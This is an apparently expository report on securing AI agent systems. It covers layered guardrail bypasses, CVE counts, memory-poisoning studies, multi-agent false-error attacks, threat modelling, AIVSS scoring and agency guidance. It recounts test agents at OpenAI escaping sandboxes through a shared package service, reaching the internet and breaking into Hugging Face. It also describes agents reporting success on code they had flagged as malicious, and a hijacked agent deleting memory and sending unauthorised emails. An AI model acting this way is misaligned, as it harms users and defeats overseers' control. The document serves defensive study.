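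Three examples show how weaknesses in different layers can combine. In the first, a database flaw lets a remote user plant false documents that the model repeats. Without the flaw, the attacker would need access to the database or to a public source it copies. In the second, someone publishes a model with a malicious package that sends users' queries to an outside server. In the third, an attacker with physical access reads the model's confidence scores as they pass between components and uses them to infer whether a particular record was in the model's training data.

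#### The guardrail demonstration

In its main demonstration, *Cascade* tries to get a harmful answer from a system with three protections. The first is a component that rewrites the user's request, which tends to disrupt carefully worded attacks. The other two are a guardrail and the main model's training to refuse harmful requests.

The attacker first uses a software flaw to crash the rewriting component. Because designers often make this component optional, the system then passes on the original request. Next, the attacker uses Rowhammer to alter the guardrail's copy of the request, so that the guardrail judges it safe. The main model's separate copy stays intact. Finally, extra text in the request, found by automated search, leads the main model to comply.

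Banerjee and colleagues tried three ways of altering the guardrail's memory. Two of them change a word's "attention", which is how much weight the word has in the guardrail's decision.

| What changes in the guardrail's memory | Guardrail misled | Main model complied | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A chosen word | 82% | 82% | 65–67% |
| Attention to a chosen word | 72% | 82% | 57–59% |
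| Attention to a random word | 94% | 82% | 75–77% |

The random change worked best because most words in a harmful request are harmless. Giving one of these harmless words enormous weight makes the other words count for little, so the attacker doesn't have to find the dangerous word.

The last column was calculated, not measured by running the whole attack. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the two measured rates by a 97.3% or 99.3% chance of causing a memory fault, which they took from earlier papers. This assumes that the steps succeed independently, but the assumption matters little here. In the random-word case, the combined success rate before allowing for failed memory faults would be between 76% and 82%, however much the successes in the two measured steps overlap.

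The steps outside the calculation matter much more. The calculation assumes that the attacker can crash the rewriting component and run a program on the same physical machine as the guardrail. The fault must also hit the right part of memory while the guardrail is holding the request. Fault rates from other experiments don't show how often that would happen, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that precise control is difficult.

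The attacker doesn't need administrator rights or physical access, but does need to know how the system is built. Finding the extra text took an average of 123 minutes on four GPUs and required access to a model's parameters. An attacker without the target's parameters could search for the text using a public model and hope that it also works on the target, as such text has in earlier research.

This is an unlikely way to attack a commercial chatbot, because simpler attacks often work. In a separate test by Banerjee and colleagues, which involved no interference with the hardware, the guardrail blocked only 63% of the harmful requests that a small model had failed to refuse.

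Parts of the attack chain are more realistic than the whole. A memory bug in the guardrail's software could have the same effect as Rowhammer without requiring shared hardware. The first step could also apply to many systems, because attackers have a reason to crash a protective component whenever the system keeps running without it.

#### The knowledge-database attack

*Cascade* also mentions a second demonstration in its abstract, in which altering a knowledge database leads an agent to send a user's data to a malicious application. The rest of the paper doesn't work through this attack or measure its success. The closest it comes is a short example about planted documents. The attacker would need write access to the database and a malicious application that the agent could call. This is much easier than timing a memory fault, and ordinary software flaws alone could make an organisation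 vulnerable. Without measurements, it is unclear how often an agent would choose the malicious application.

### What vulnerability counts measure

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, about 2.7% of all CVEs published in those years. The team searched a CVE database for keywords, then used a language model to check the matches and sort them into eight overlapping categories.

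| Category | CVEs | Share of the 6,086 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPUs and other AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% |
| Model security | 876 | 14.4% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% |
| Agents | 363 | 6.0% |
| Supply chain | 114 | 1.9% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% |

The total depends heavily on what counts as AI-related. The largest category includes Nvidia's drivers, the software that lets a computer use its graphics chips. Many people use those chips for purposes other than AI. These CVEs are mostly memory bugs in software, so they aren't evidence that hardware faults like those in *Cascade* are common, but some could let an attacker escape from a container or gain higher privileges on a machine that runs models.

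The number of AI-related CVEs rose by 34.6% in 2025, compared with 17.9% for all CVEs, and the number involving agents rose from 74 to 263. Girnus and colleagues conclude that attackers are following AI into everyday use, which may be true, but CVEs record reported flaws, not attacks. The yearly total of AI-related CVEs rose from 194 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. Some of the recent rise may likewise come from more researchers looking for flaws.

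The MCP figure is especially doubtful because the abbreviation has other meanings. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 CVE records and found that only 24 were vulnerabilities in the protocol's software. Trend's count of 102 includes 95 from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven appear to predate the protocol's release in November 2024. The two studies may have used different criteria, but Trend's description of its method gives no error rate for the language model's sorting.

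Even an accurate count would miss Agentjacking, the attack that uses fake error reports, because it has no CVE. It might also miss combinations of tools that cause harm even though each tool works as its developers intended.

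## Memory, shared services and teams of agents

Closing a hijacked agent's session often ends the attack, because the planted text disappears with the context. But the attack can continue if the agent has saved the text to memory, left something on a service that other agents use, or passed instructions to another agent. In controlled experiments, researchers have measured how attacks spread through memory and messages. For shared services, the best evidence is a single incident at OpenAI, which shows what can happen but not how often.

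### Instructions that outlast a conversation

ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a security researcher's blog post from September 2024, describes how a web page could exploit this feature in ChatGPT's Mac app. When a user asked the app to read the page, text on it led the model to save the attacker's instruction as a memory. That instruction caused the app to send everything the user typed, and ChatGPT's replies, to the attacker's server in every later conversation.

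SpAIware combined two weaknesses. A stranger's text could be saved in ChatGPT's memory, which the system treated as the user's own preferences, and the app could send data to outside servers by loading images from them. The researcher had reported the image problem in April 2023. OpenAI partly fixed it in the web version that December, but the Mac app came out later with the same flaw. In May 2024, OpenAI closed a separate report about planted memories, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. The researcher demonstrated the combined attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix blocked the images but not the planted memories, so a web page could still add false information about the user to ChatGPT's memory.

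### How often planted memories work

A planted memory does harm only if the system saves it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step separately. They made 700 pairs, each combining an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory about the user. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how an agent used its tools.

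When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of the memories aimed at tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when its surrounding software was modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently.

For the later steps, the researchers placed false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions. The system retrieved a false memory at least 90% of the time when the user's request was related to it, and at most 18% of the time when the request was unrelated. Once a false memory about tools was in the context of a related task, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases.

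Attacks on related agent tasks succeeded across all three steps between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. The difference between models seems to come mostly from the first step, saving the false memory. Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories aimed at tools, but in related tasks it acted on 60% of those it was given.

Pulipaka and colleagues also planted memories through the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, succeeding in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They used only attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that these attacks carry over to real products, not that 96% of all attempts would succeed.

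Their defences worked much better on some models than on others. An optimised warning in the system instructions cut Kimi K2.6's rate of saving false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 64.6%. With the same type of warning, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none, even under the adaptive attack.

### Memory systems differ too

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers added an attacker's instruction to one tool result, usually in the first task, and didn't interfere again. Each task began with a fresh context, so the instruction could influence later tasks only through memory. A run counted as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task.

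| Memory system | Ordinary planted text | Text optimised for the memory system | Memory already holding about 48 conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

The last column comes from longer runs that mixed several kinds of task, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. But Yang and colleagues also ran the mixed tasks without the earlier conversations, and found that a full memory reduced the share of affected tasks in every system, because the planted text had to compete with more memories when the system searched for relevant ones. Letta's zero doesn't show that a new installation is safe. When its memory started empty and the attacker used optimised text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 46% of later tasks,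 the highest share of any system.

The design of these memory systems strongly affected how often planted text was saved and later returned, though none of them was built as a defence in this experiment. Graphiti saved the ordinary planted text in 98% of runs but returned it for only a third of later tasks, perhaps because it retrieves short facts about how things are related instead of the full record. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts before saving, saved the planted text in only 61% of runs.

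An agent that retrieves a planted instruction and follows it might also save a record of doing so, and that record could influence later tasks. Deleting the original entry might therefore not be enough to clean the memory. Several entries that agree with one another may make the instruction look like an established practice.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two complete agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and finds Hermes much easier to poison. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its saved notes automatically at the start of each session. Two agents are too few to establish that these features cause the difference, but the result suggests a trade-off between resistance to poisoning and performance on long projects, which the same features improve.

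None of these experiments used a triage assistant, but such an assistant could face the same danger. Suppose it closes an alert after reading a false claim that the source address belongs to an authorised tester. If it saves that claim, it might close next month's alerts from the same address even if the attacker no longer repeats the claim, which by then would look like the SOC's own experience.

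### A package service that linked isolated tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into production systems at Hugging Face. The tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which was supposed to keep it off the open internet. OpenAI gave the agents access to an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, so they could get the software packages they needed. Many runs shared this service and used the same credentials.

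OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the problem back to training runs in May.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent left a request for a file on the package service, and agents in other runs found such notes and began exchanging information |
| By 26 May | Agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service |
| 26 June–4 July | Agents took administrator control of the service, and their heavy use eventually made it unavailable |
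| 5–7 July | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents found another way to exchange messages and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed credentials online and broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face and announced its models' role |

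The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, adds that the agents broke into four accounts across four public services. They used an unsecured system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base for the attack, but Modal's own infrastructure wasn't breached.

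The agents didn't need a security flaw to first exchange messages, because they used credentials OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. A sandbox can therefore work correctly and still fail to isolate a run if it connects to a service where agents in one run can leave information for agents in another. This resembles the older result that two secure machines can leak information when connected.

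OpenAI's repairs in early July included removing the shared credentials from new runs and blocking the flaws it knew about, but agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. OpenAI notes that these agents used a model trained while the earlier messages and internet access were available. Training may therefore have carried the behaviour into new runs, though the timing alone doesn't prove this. If it did, cleaning the service would not have removed the behaviour.

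People also had a chance to intervene. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to a test in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time.

The agents were looking for solutions to their test, not following instructions planted by an outside attacker, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products use. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how likely a commercial agent is to do the same. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI. However, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* records that researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction in September, which OpenAI called consistent with activity it was already investigating.

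### False reports between agents

Agents that work as a team are designed to exchange messages. Typically an orchestrator, often itself a model, divides a job among specialised agents and uses their reports to decide what to do next. One agent might read files while another runs code. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested whether an attacker could take over such a team through a single web page or file in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*.

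The attack put a false error message in the hostile material. The reading agent passed the message on, and the orchestrator treated it as a genuine report about the task and told the code-running agent to run the attacker's program. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the attacker's text gained authority when a trusted agent repeated it.

The researchers tested five ways of organising agents in three open-source frameworks, using four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. They report that the main web attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the set-up. Simple averages of their per-model results are higher, at 49% to 77%. Earlier kinds of prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time in the set-ups where the researchers tried them.

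A model's refusals can be a poor guide to a team's behaviour. Teams running on GPT-4o never carried out the harmful action when a user openly asked for it, but they ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of attempts when the false error message made running it look like a step in an ordinary task.

Some agents noticed the danger but didn't prevent it. In several runs, a coding agent wrote warnings beside the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the agent to run the code. In another run, one agent refused to write malicious code, a second wrote it with a warning not to run it, and a third ran it.

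Triedman and colleagues varied the attack but didn't test the same false messages on a single agent with the same tools. A single agent might have been misled too, so the experiment shows that teams are vulnerable but not how much dividing the work adds to the vulnerability. Newer models may also respond very differently.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, a less controlled test, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own machines, email accounts and persistent memory, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run commands freely and edit their own instructions. Over fourteen days, twenty AI researchers used them and tried to make them fail.

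One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to help write rules for its Discord server and save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful instructions, which Ash followed. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. The published account doesn't describe any other agent adopting the rules, so it shows only an attempt to spread the compromise.

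Agents didn't always retain suspicion as well as they retained the planted rules. When a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner, Ash spotted the deception because the account's underlying identifier hadn't changed. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier deception and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access.

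Other attacks failed. One agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast a malicious message to other agents. In another case, a researcher asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to manipulate them, and Mira agreed to be more cautious. Agents can spread warnings through the same kind of channel that spreads harmful instructions.

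Agreement between agents can also be misleading. The agents Doug and Mira both correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but each checked the claim by asking the supposedly compromised Discord account. If the claim had been true, both would have trusted the impostor.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how common they are. They chose which cases to publish and didn't record every failed attempt, so counting the successes and failures wouldn't give a meaningful rate.

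### Unsafe teams without an attacker

Teams can behave less safely than single agents even when nobody is attacking them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

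The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and usually ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

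More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. Testing one agent, or even a team on another task, may therefore reveal little about how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer had one piece of the software to write, and the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished product, notice that it missed sick patients or try to fix it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models, but fell to 4 when the researchers controlled for those three behaviours.

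This is fairly good evidence for their explanation, but it has weaknesses. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours after seeing each run's outcome, though it had to quote the agents' records to support its labels. The explanation also fitted the news recommender less well, because the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there for only one model.

Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole product, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task and, in the news task, closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6.

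This may help explain why adding agents improved the triage system built by Tsegai and colleagues, which gave one agent the job of challenging the proposed verdict. It also suggests that a safety lead responsible for acting on warnings could prevent some of the failures in Triedman's teams, where agents warned about malicious code but their team ran it anyway.

However, an agent that can change every file is also a valuable target. A safety lead misled by a planted message could do more damage than a misled agent limited to one part of the software. Srinivasan and colleagues had no attacker in their experiments, so they didn't test this risk. A designer could reduce it by letting the safety lead stop a release but not rewrite other agents' work, though the lead might then be less effective at fixing the problems it finds.

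## Mapping and scoring the risks of a whole system

Threat modelling lets a team find many of these weaknesses on paper, before anyone attacks the system. The team lists the system's parts and the things worth protecting, draws how data moves between the parts, and marks the trust boundaries. It then looks for paths that begin with something a stranger can write and end with an action only a trusted person should be able to take, and decides which to block first.

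A system diagram has to include connections that nobody intended. For example, a diagram of OpenAI's tests that showed the package service only as a source of software would have left out agents' ability to leave messages there.

### Two ways to misuse a triage agent

Suppose a company's alert-triage agent can read tickets and isolate machines, which means cutting them off from the network so that an intruder can no longer use them. The agent's account can isolate any machine in the company.

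The assets to protect include the customer payment server, the log collector that feeds the SIEM, and the isolation account. The system's parts are the public web server, the SIEM, the help-desk software that holds the tickets, the model with the software that runs it, and the isolation tool.

Strangers can get text into the tickets in two ways. When a detection rule fires, the SIEM opens a ticket and copies in details such as the username from a login attempt. The help desk opens a ticket for every email sent to its public address. Either way, the text crosses a trust boundary before it reaches the model, and the model's request to isolate a machine crosses another.

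Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, draw such systems as causal threat graphs. Each point in the graph is a stage in the system's work or a state it can be in, and each arrow shows how one leads to the next. The analyst labels every arrow with the attacker's technique and the condition that has to hold, then marks where a defence could break the link. For the triage agent, the arrows are:

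| From | To | What the attacker does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Web server log | Types text into the username field | The login page is public |
| Web server log | Ticket | Nothing more | A detection rule fires and copies the username |
| Stranger | Ticket | Sends an email | The help desk accepts mail from anyone |
| Ticket | Model's context | Nothing more | The agent opens the ticket |
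| Model's context | Isolation request | Relies on the planted text | The model believes it |
| Isolation request | Disconnected machine | Nothing more | The account can isolate that machine |

One harmful path starts at the login page, where a stranger enters a username that looks like a SOC note about an infected payment server. The agent isolates the server, and customers can't pay. The other starts with an email from someone posing as a contractor, who reports that the log collector is behaving strangely. The agent isolates the collector, the SIEM stops receiving logs, and the attacker can break in with much less chance of being noticed.

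I would be cautious about ranking these two by cost alone.

A payment outage could be very expensive, but staff would notice it within minutes and could reverse it. Missing logs might hide an intrusion for months. The attack path that leads to missing logs is harder because the attacker needs to know the collector's name, but it probably still deserves to come first at most companies.

A filter on help-desk email would block only the contractor's story, and cleaning up usernames in the SIEM would block only the fake SOC note. Both paths work only if the agent's account can disconnect a server. If the company removes that permission and leaves servers to its analysts, the agent can't carry out either attack, whatever the model outputs. An analyst could still act on a bad recommendation, so the analyst needs to see the original evidence. The agent would keep its permissions on laptops, where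 a mistake does less harm. The change would also cover a poisoned threat feed that the company subscribes to next year, because that path would depend on the same account.

A safeguard on the isolation tool would not stop a cover story that persuades the agent to leave an infected machine connected, because the agent never calls the tool. The example paths that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe end in unsafe actions, such as a changed system file, but here the harm comes from inaction. A team mapping a triage agent should add "real intrusion dismissed" as a separate end point, or the graph will omit the attack with the most evidence behind it.

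### What each method takes in and produces

Threat graphs are one of several methods, each used to answer different questions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, keeps lists of common risks. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems, similar to the ATT&CK catalogue for ordinary computer networks. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into layers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) builds up the risk of a whole system from the risks of its components.

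| Method | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Causal threat graph | Components, data flows and the attacker's starting points | Paths to harmful actions, and places to block them |
| NVIDIA's compositional assessment | Component risks and how the components interact | System-level risks, including small faults that grow as they spread |
| OWASP's agentic lists | A description of the agent | Types of risk to check for |
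| MITRE ATLAS | A known or suspected attack | A standard name for each technique |
| MAESTRO | The system's architecture | Risks sorted by layer |
| Data-flow analysis | Source code | Routes from untrusted data to dangerous functions |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also provide details that can be used to fill in a graph. They distinguish five kinds of attacker: an outsider with no special access, someone who controls content the agent reads, someone who tampers with its software supply chain, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service it relies on. They also list how long a compromise lasts at each entry point. An injected prompt may last for one session, while a poisoned search index can mislead the agent until someone cleans it.

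Ghosh and colleagues separate two groups of risk. Residual risks are the model's own weaknesses that remain after its developer has tested it in isolation. Emergent risks come from the workflow, such as tools that become dangerous in combination, effects that spread between agents, and autonomy that grows beyond what anyone intended. A team can't learn about emergent risks from the model's own test results. To find both kinds of risk, the researchers mostly attack the running system with other AI models, so their method needs a working system, whereas a team can draw a threat graph from a design.

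OWASP has more than one list of risks for agents, which can cause confusion. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with "Agent Goal Hijack" as the first entry. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) explains that in this attack, untrusted content redirects what the agent is trying to do. OWASP's scoring system uses a different list of ten, headed by tool misuse and access control violations. It puts goal and instruction manipulation last, although OWASP says experts' views of severity determined the order. The lists may use different criteria, but a team that starts at the top and runs out of time would check different risks depending on which list it chose. OWASP (2026) also updated its separate list for language-model applications in September.

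MAESTRO's seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem. Going through them helps analysts notice a missing part, such as the log collector. But both attacks on the triage agent cross several layers, so someone still has to connect the layers. ATLAS is similarly limited, because its shared names for techniques help a SOC compare an incident with other people's but don't show whether a technique works on the SOC's own system.

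#### Tracing untrusted data through code

Data-flow analysis can find some paths automatically. An engineer marks the places where untrusted data enters a program, such as a function that reads web requests, and the functions that could do harm, such as one that runs system commands. The software then looks for paths from the first to the second that lack an adequate check. These flaws are common enough to be worth looking for. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 remote-code-execution flaws across 11 frameworks, with working exploits.

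A language model interrupts the trace because no line of code shows how an email that goes in leads to an isolation request that comes out. A scanner can conservatively treat anything in the context as a possible influence on any tool call. For the triage agent, this correctly connects the help-desk inbox to the isolation tool, but it also connects the inbox to every other tool the agent has. The result may be a long list of routes that doesn't show which ones an attacker could realistically use.

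### How AIVSS calculates a score

The industry usually rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP's AIVSS raises that score according to what an AI agent can do. Version 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, came out on 19 March and requires CVSS 4.0 scores.

In OWASP's example, a database flaw in a passive reporting tool might expose records to someone who knows how to exploit it. An agent with the same flaw could read the records, work out which ones matter and email them to a competitor without further help.

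The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- how far it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- how far natural language controls its actions
- how much it uses its surroundings to make decisions
- how unpredictable it is
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- how long it remembers things
- whether it can change identity
- how much it works with other agents
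- whether it can modify itself

The calculation then has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP uses a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1 unless the assessor has reason to choose otherwise.

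In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 (medium severity), and the ten factors add up to 7.5.

Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9

That is high severity, just below the critical threshold of 9. When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP sensibly advises restricting the agent, for example by giving it fewer tools or a shorter memory, because patching the original flaw alone won't lower the score much.

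#### Where the formula loses information

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it brings the scores of different flaws closer together. In OWASP's first six examples, the CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores range only from 8.9 to 10. Five of the six are critical, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent. With the default settings and factors that add up to 7.5, even a flaw with a CVSS score near zero would get an AIVSS score of about 7.3, which counts as high. A company with a capable agent could get a long list of urgent problems and little help in choosing between them.

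The choice of mitigation factor can matter more than all the detail in the ten factors. OWASP's tool-misuse example scores 9.9 (critical) with weak defences, 8.2 (high) with partial ones and 6.6 (medium) with strong ones. Two assessors who disagree only about how good the defences are could therefore give very different advice. The score with strong defences is also well below the flaw's CVSS score of 9.4, even though OWASP describes CVSS as the floor.

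Scoring a single factor also involves judgement, but has less effect on the result. In the public-relations example, OWASP gives the agent the maximum score for self-modification because the agent retrieves information from a poisoned database. Under OWASP's own scoring guide, only agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, should get that score. Scoring the factor as 0 would lower the result from 8.9 to 8.4, which is still high severity.

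### Scores for single flaws and attack chains

An attack chain can be serious even if each step would score low by itself. In the MCP server whose file-writing tool could help forbidden commands get past its command tool, each tool might look fairly safe when rated alone, so averaging the two scores or taking the higher one would hide the danger. OWASP also warns against averaging because the scores only rank flaws, so the difference between 5 and 6 need not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10.

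CVSS version 4.0 partly solves this. It rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems, and OWASP asks assessors to consider everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. A single score can then reflect the consequences of a chain, but only after someone has found the chain. Ghosh and colleagues consider CVSS suitable for ordinary security flaws but insufficient for judging how a weakness in one component could harm users of the whole system.

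The triage agent presents a more basic problem, because attacks on it can work even if none of its parts has a flaw. The web server is supposed to log usernames, the help desk is supposed to accept email, and the isolation tool does what its account allows. The formula therefore has no CVSS score to raise. A list of vulnerabilities would also omit the permission to isolate servers, although removing that permission blocks both attacks.

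A better approach is to treat each complete path as one finding and record where it starts, what conditions it needs, what harm it causes and which changes would break it. A team can still use AIVSS to describe how serious the path is. For deciding what to fix, though, the number of dangerous paths a change would break may be more useful than the score of any flaw along them. OWASP's team is also working on a companion method that uses decision trees to choose actions based on scores.

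### Would another team find the same risks?

Of these methods, data-flow scanners have the most direct evidence about missed risks, because VIPER-MCP was tested on servers already known to be vulnerable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example shows how to draw a graph, but not how much a typical team would leave out. OWASP has worked examples and a survey in which contributors ranked the risks, but neither shows whether two assessors would give the same flaw the same score. OWASP calls its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. Attacking a system, as Ghosh and colleagues do, can reveal a path missing from the map, but a failed attack doesn't show that the map is complete.

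A company could get a rough estimate by having two teams map the same system separately, using a method that ecologists use to count animals:

Estimated total = (paths found by team A × paths found by team B) ÷ paths found by both

If one team finds 12 paths, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 are probably missing. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all paths are equally easy to find. If both teams use the same OWASP list, they will tend to overlook the same paths, and the estimate will be too low.

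### The six agencies' advice

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which sorts the risks of agents into five categories and gives an invented scenario for each.

| Category | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments |
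| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old permission checks, so an attacker who controls its scheduling component can reach customer accounts |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an agent that installs updates to clean up the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Agents keep passing tasks to one another until the system is overloaded, then accept false results and a malicious tool |
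| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment or record, and nobody can tell which one caused the error |

The categories overlap. In the purchasing scenario, the attacker acts under the agent's identity, so the logs look normal. This makes the attack a problem of accountability as well as privilege. The categories therefore work better as a set of questions than as a way to count risks.

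Much of the advice concerns what agents are allowed to do. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and they want software to check permissions whenever the agent acts, not just when it starts. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Requests to delete logs should require a person's approval, and agents should have no write access to the logs that record their activity. Organisations should begin with limited access and expand it gradually. For threat modelling, the agencies recommend up-to-date lists such as OWASP's and ATLAS.

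This advice supports leaving decisions about servers to the analysts rather than the triage agent, since the agencies want human approval wherever a mistake would do serious harm. The agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks, because their guidance explains how to combine approval by several agents with human approval for high-stakes actions. But a strict reading of their advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work might rule out letting a triage agent isolate anything, or even read sensitive tickets.

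The agencies also suggest that agents check one another's work. These checks are more useful when each agent uses different evidence, unlike the two agents on Discord, which relied on the same suspect account. The agencies do recommend several independent monitoring systems.

### NIST's unfinished standards

The agencies also warn that standards for agents are immature. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on such standards, but most of what it has produced is either still in draft or voluntary. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and permissions by 2 April. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported that NIST also planned listening sessions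 for finance, health care and education.

By June, the identity paper had received more than 200 public comments, according to *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST was also drafting "overlays", which adapt its existing security controls to AI systems. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the second post in NIST's series on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do.

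A more complete document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), followed on 9 November. It proposes common terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. The public can comment until 18 December. Shared terms would make it easier to compare two teams' threat models, but wouldn't ensure that either threat model was complete.

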